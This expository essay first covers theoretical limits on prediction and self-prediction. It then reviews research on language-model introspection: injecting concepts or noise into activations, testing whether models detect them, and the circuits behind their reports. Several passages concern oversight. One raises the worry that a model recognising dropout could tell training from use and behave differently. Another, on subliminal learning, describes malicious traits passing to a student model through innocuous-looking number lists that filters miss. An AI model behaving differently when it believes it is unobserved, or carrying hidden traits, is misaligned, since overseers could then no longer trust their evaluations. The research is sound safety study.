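$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} d_t^{\,2}\Big]\le \frac{(K+C)\ln 2}{2},$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that states the rule and *C* is a constant that depends on the predictor. If *K* + *C* were 100 bits, the predictor would on average make fewer than 3,500 forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1, however long it ran. Infra-Bayesian learners also work with such partial rules, but they use them to choose actions, while this result covers only forecasts.

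Kusum also builds a predictor whose forecasts encode its entire hypothesis class. After each of the openings 0, 10, 110 and so on, its forecast is 1/3 + *p*/3, where *p* is a probability that one of its hypotheses assigns. Anyone who knows the code can recover *p* from the forecast, and can reconstruct every hypothesis from the forecasts the predictor would make after all the openings. No sequence begins with two of these openings, so the encoding changes at most one forecast in any actual sequence, and the predictor remains about as good as before. The predictor therefore has a complete description of its hypotheses, but the description contains no information about which one is true.

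### What remains unpredicted

A random answer removes the paradox but does not predict what the contrary machine will do. This is hardly a defect for the machine in the table, because its output depends on a coin toss, so there is nothing to predict beyond the correct probability, one half.

Putnam's contrary sequence is different, because each digit is the opposite of whichever one the predictor thinks more likely. A predictor with a reflective oracle gives some weight to a fair coin, so it can do worse than the coin by only a fixed number of bits. It never gives the actual digit of this sequence a probability above one half, so its forecasts must approach one half. Like the market in logical induction, it stops falling further behind the coin. But it never learns the sequence, even though anyone who could compare its forecasts exactly with one half could easily predict each digit. With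 the oracle, the class includes the learner but not this sequence.

Limit-computability is also weaker than it sounds. Wyeth and colleagues say that a program can approximate their solution as closely as one likes, but under their definition the precision is unknown. Suppose a program runs another program and outputs "it never stops" until the other one stops, if it ever does. The output changes at most once and is eventually right, but someone who reads "it never stops" after a million steps can't tell whether it is final. An engineer who ran the approximation of a reflective oracle for a week would also get an answer without a margin of error. Always stopping after a fixed time would make Putnam's argument apply again, as it does for Levin's mixture.

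The players must also share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they suggest it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. It is easier to justify for a single agent that predicts itself, because the agent can use one oracle for all its beliefs, and the world around it doesn't have to use any.

An agent may not need a complete self-model. A delivery robot can plan its route using only two numbers about itself, its speed and its remaining battery life. This model omits nearly everything about the robot, including the planning program, but the robot arrives on time because those details hardly affect the journey. If planning takes long enough to matter, the robot can add a third number for the average delay. Most self-prediction in practice uses partial models like this one, and theorems about complete self-models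 don't rule them out.

How much an agent is harmed by a rough self-model depends on whether anyone exploits its errors. Suppose Ann believes that she shows heads half the time, but she actually does so 55 percent of the time. If Bob plays at random, her mistake doesn't hurt her. If he has counted how often she shows heads, he shows tails every time and wins the 55 percent of rounds in which she shows heads. If her choices also follow a pattern that she hasn't noticed, he may win nearly every round.

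## Language models asked about disturbances in their own processing

Bob can check Ann's belief about herself by counting how often she shows heads, but a language model's reports about its own processing are harder to check. These models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing description whether or not anything inside it matches. Researchers get around this by changing something inside the model, asking the model about it, and comparing the answer with what they did.

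### An input that is not in the text

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a series of layers to predict the next token. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its *activations*, which the next layer uses to calculate new ones. The open model OLMo 3 32B, for example, has 64 layers and 5,120 activations per token at each layer.

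Anyone who runs the model can change these numbers while it reads, without changing a word of the text. Some patterns of activations correspond to concepts. To find the pattern for bread, an experimenter can record the activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average for prompts about other words. If each token had only three activations, with values of (2, 5, 1) for bread and (2, 3, 2) on average, the pattern would be (0, 2, −1). The experimenter then adds a multiple of it to the activations of an unrelated text:

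$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where *h* is the original list, *v* is the pattern and α is the strength of the injection. A strong enough injection makes the model write about bread.

A language model normally takes in only text. An injection is therefore an input that it could not discover by reading its text more carefully, and ordinary training on text gives it no examples of one.

### Concepts injected into Claude

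In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this method on nine of Anthropic's Claude models, of which Opus 4.1 was the newest. Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. Lindsey repeated this with 50 randomly selected words, such as "dust", "poetry" and "secrecy".

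To count a trial as a success, Lindsey required the model to report an injected thought before it named the word. Injecting "ocean" makes a model more likely to write about the ocean, and the model could then infer the injection from its own odd sentence. By this standard, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Without an injection, the publicly released models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials. A model with a false-alarm rate of 3 percent would still have about a one in twenty chance of giving no false alarms in 100 trials, but at a rate of 20 percent that result would be extremely unlikely.

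To check whether an injection might make a model answer yes to everything, Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The same injections did not make it answer yes more often.

Most trials failed, though. Weak injections often had no effect on the report, and strong ones dominated the answer. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed, so the injection had affected what it wrote without the model reporting it.

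Even successful reports contain claims that nobody can check. After Lindsey injected the concept "constellations", Opus 4.1 described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly in my processing". Lindsey could not tell whether anything in the model corresponded to the Big Dipper or to vividness, and warns that models may make up such details. The reports also depend on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

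Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how such a report can go wrong. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's own answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the bread pattern into the activations before the word, the model accepted "bread" as intended, which was false because Lindsey had chosen the word. The model's report therefore depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text.

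### Locating a disturbance

As a test, concept injection has the drawback of pushing the model towards the word that counts as the right answer. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using disturbances that have no meaning. *Dropout* sets each activation to zero with some probability and scales up the rest to compensate. With a probability of one half, (2, 5, 1, 3) might become (4, 0, 0, 6). *Gaussian noise* adds a random number from a bell curve centred on zero to each activation.

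Fornasiere and colleagues showed eight open models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one, and asked which sentence had been disturbed. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80 percent of the time or more, and most reached 100 percent. A model might get this result by picking the disturbed sentence whatever the question, so they also asked easy questions about the content, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would answer only half of these correctly, but over a range of strengths the models stayed above 95 percent.

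Locating a disturbance may be less impressive than it sounds. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences and added a pattern to the model's activations on one of them. They then compared the model's answer about which sentence was altered with that of a separate classifier. For each sentence, the classifier calculates a weighted sum of the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, and it picks the sentence with the highest sum. A classifier this simple can succeed only if the location is easy to read from those activations.

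| Model and injection | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training, injection at layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model, injection at layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model, injection at layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Before training, when the model's weights were still random, the classifier found the right sentence 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. The model's design passes information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a disturbance leaves a trace whether or not the model has learned anything. Nobody would credit a random network with introspection, so the trace alone can't be evidence of it.

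The comparison in the first row is not quite fair, because the classifier had learned from 288 labelled trials and the model had received none. The model had also completed well under 1 percent of its training, so it may not have been able to follow the question. The layer 6 result is more informative, because the released model can answer the question and its activations contain the location, yet it still gives the wrong answer more often than not. Rubin and colleagues argue that finding a disturbed sentence is too easy to show that a model could also explain its reasoning faithfully. They do not conclude that models cannot introspect.

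### Naming the disturbance

Fornasiere and colleagues also disturbed the models' processing of a single sentence and asked them whether the cause was dropout or noise. Many models did slightly better than chance on average, but only two, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became more accurate as each kind of disturbance grew stronger.

Qwen3-32B strongly preferred the answer "dropout". At the lowest strengths, it gave that answer in 95.8 percent of dropout trials but answered "noise" in only 4.4 percent of noise trials, an average of 50 percent correct. At the highest strengths, the figures were 99.0 and 14.5 percent, an average of about 57 percent. The evidence was stronger when Fornasiere and colleagues replaced the labels with "masking" and "jitter", because the model had almost no preference between them. It then identified up to 86.7 percent of noise trials. Fifty pairs of unrelated labels,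 such as "X" and "Y", did not produce the same pattern.

Most of the other models could learn the distinction from a few labelled examples in the prompt. The two Qwen models learned less well when the labels were swapped, which suggests that they already connected the right words with the disturbances. This connection is hard to explain because, according to their documentation, none of the eight models was trained with either disturbance, so their only exposure to dropout and noise was through text. Fornasiere and colleagues ruled out several explanations but did not find the mechanism. They are also concerned that, because developers use dropout mainly during training, a model that recognised it could tell training from ordinary use and behave differently in each.

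Models are much better at detecting that a concept was injected than at identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9 percent of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, everyday words, whatever the injected concept was.

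Lederman and Mahowald argue that the correct names come from a different process. An injection makes the model more likely to write the injected word, so it sometimes writes that word when it has to name something. Three further results support them:

- When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer, Qwen detected almost as many injections. But when the injection had entered at a middle or late layer, its answers mentioned the right concept far less often.
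- When they placed the concept word in the conversation beforehand, it helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection.
- Wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer. Correct ones came later, after as many as 43 words on average for one injection layer, as if the injection needed time to overcome the default guess.

Lederman and Mahowald still call the detection introspection, and compare it with the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential 1977 theory that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. But their control questions leave some doubt about the detection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At one of the layers where this problem was small, it still claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had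 hands, and agreed in 16 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection in itself more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so a tendency to agree does not fully explain its answers, but a single yes from this model is weak evidence.

### Tampering or just something odd

In Lindsey's test, a model needs to detect only that its state is unusual, because every unusual trial is also a trial with an injection. It need not identify the cause, just as a person who wakes up feeling strange may be right that something is wrong without knowing whether they have a fever or slept badly.

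In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can distinguish an injection into their activations from a strange prompt. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt opens with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" but the activations are left unchanged. Of the five open models they tested, Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported tampering of any kind, and the other four often mistook the strange prompt for an injection. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 10.9 percent of trials with a real injection, 48.5 percent of trials with only a strange prompt, and none of the trials with neither.

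Those models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", so a model that detected something odd had no better way to report it than to answer "injection". Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows.

| What happened | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injection" | Answered "prompt" |
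|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Strange prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

About 45 percent of these answers are correct if the three conditions are equally common, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The model answers "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a strange prompt. But it is almost as likely to attribute a real injection to the prompt as to identify it correctly. With another wording of the instructions, it performed close to chance.

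Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They do not claim that the models lack introspection, and they think researchers could probably train a model to separate the two cases. However, they doubt that even a perfect score would show that the model introspects. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceed some size might detect every injection, but nothing in it would represent the activations *as* its own. Singh and colleagues think that introspection in the strong sense requires such a representation, and that researchers would have to look inside the model to find one.

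This is a high standard, and not everyone who uses the word "introspection" accepts it. Lindsey also requires an internal representation of the model's own state, but it need only represent that the state is unusual. By that definition, a detector of anomalies in the model's own activations could count as introspective even if it could not identify their source.

### The circuit behind the answer

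In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of language models, mainly Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. They used a tool that breaks a layer's activity into many simpler patterns, called features, and found two groups of features that together determine whether the model reports an injection.

The first group, called gates, promotes the answer "no". The most important gate is most active when nothing has been injected, so "no" is the default. The second group sits in earlier layers, just after the injection, and contains hundreds of thousands of features. Each responds to a push in one direction, and together they cover many directions. When an injection activates enough of them, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes".

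Macar and colleagues tested this by intervening on the gates. Resetting the gates to the activity they would have had without an injection reduced detection from about 39.5 percent of injections to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' activity from trials with an injection into trials without one, the model reported an injected thought up to 25.1 percent of the time. When they made the model guess the injected concept, resetting the gates reduced its accuracy less, from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. The separation between detection and naming that Lederman and Mahowald inferred from the answers therefore also appears in the model's internal processing.

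The circuit also explains why models report less than they detect. Macar and colleagues suspected that training models to refuse harmful requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. Removing the pattern of activations behind refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar effect in trials where the model answered "no". In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the last layers suppressed them.

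The gates are much weaker in the base model, before developers train it to act as an assistant. The base model reported an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, the ability to detect injections first appeared when training began to use pairs of answers, one better than the other. Base models can already pick out a disturbed sentence from nine, but for that they only have to compare the sentences. To say whether there was a disturbance, a model also needs a standard for how much disturbance is normal.

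These results make it unlikely that the reports are just a side effect of a push towards answering "yes". For some pairs of concepts, the model detected a push in one direction and also in exactly the opposite direction, which a single "yes" direction could not explain. But the results do not resolve Singh and colleagues' objection, because Macar and colleagues themselves describe the circuit as a mechanism for detecting anomalies and did not test whether a strange prompt would suppress the same gates.

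### What an outsider could not know

Introspection is usually supposed to give *privileged access*, meaning information about one's own state that an outsider could not get from the same inputs. In injection tests, the text is the same with or without the injection, so an outsider could not detect the injection from the text alone. Tests without injections have to show in some other way that the model is using information an outsider lacks.

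Some experiments fail to show that a model is inspecting itself. In one design, researchers label each of many sentences according to the model's activations, show the model some labelled examples, and ask it to predict the remaining labels. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that had access only to the sentences' initial representations, before any layer had processed them in context. These classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. The model could therefore have predicted the labels from the input, without inspecting itself.

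Felix Binder and colleagues made a better case in 2024 by training models to predict their own answers to questions and training other models on records of those same answers. The models predicted themselves more accurately than the others could. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access but point out, as Binder and colleagues had, that a model could succeed by working out the answer it would give and then reporting the property it was asked to predict. Any program with its own code can predict its output this way, without observing how it produces that output.

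In the most carefully controlled experiment that Singh and colleagues discuss, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, for example between apartments. The researchers randomly set how much each person cared about five features of an apartment and never stated these preferences in the training data. When they later asked the models how much each feature mattered, the models' reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove their choices. Untrained versions of the models could not guess the weights. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for kinds of choice that those examples did not cover.

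An outsider could not have known these weights from the question alone, but could estimate them by watching the model make many choices. Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge that training may have stored a fact about the preferences alongside the preferences themselves. The model's report would then come from that stored fact, much as people recall their blood type, rather than from observing a decision as it happens.

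### An influence that leaves nothing to detect

In all these experiments, someone knew what the model should report. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an influence that is much harder to find, which they called *subliminal learning*. They instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards, although its training data never mentioned an animal.

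Harmful traits spread the same way. In one case, the numbers came from a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code. The copy trained on them gave harmful answers to ordinary questions almost 10 percent of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Copies trained on numbers from harmless models gave such answers less than 1 percent of the time.

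The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same base model. To see why, take a simplified case in which a single internal setting *w* affects both a model's preference for owls and its choice of numbers. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises *w* from 1 to 1.2, which also slightly changes the numbers it produces. A student that starts at 1 and learns to reproduce those numbers will also move towards 1.2, which increases its preference for owls. In a different model, the setting that affects the numbers may have nothing to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this for a single, sufficiently small training step.

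Cloud and colleagues asked language models to pick out the number lists that carried a trait, and the models could not do so reliably. Showing the lists to a model in its prompt did not pass on the trait either. The trait is therefore not a message hidden in the numbers that a careful reader could decode.

Simon Schrodi and colleagues reproduced the effect later in 2025 and traced it to the small share of tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Leaving these tokens out of the training mostly removed the effect. To find them, however, the researchers had to compare what several teachers would have written, which nobody can do from the number lists alone. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, were also usually enough to suppress the effect.

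An injection disturbs a model that otherwise works as before, so the disturbance can be compared with the model's normal activity. In subliminal learning, training changes the model itself, and the new preference becomes part of its normal activity. A student model that has come to prefer owls can report this correctly, and Cloud and colleagues measured the effect by asking it. But the student has no evidence of where the preference came from, because its training data contain only numbers and nothing unusual happens while it answers.
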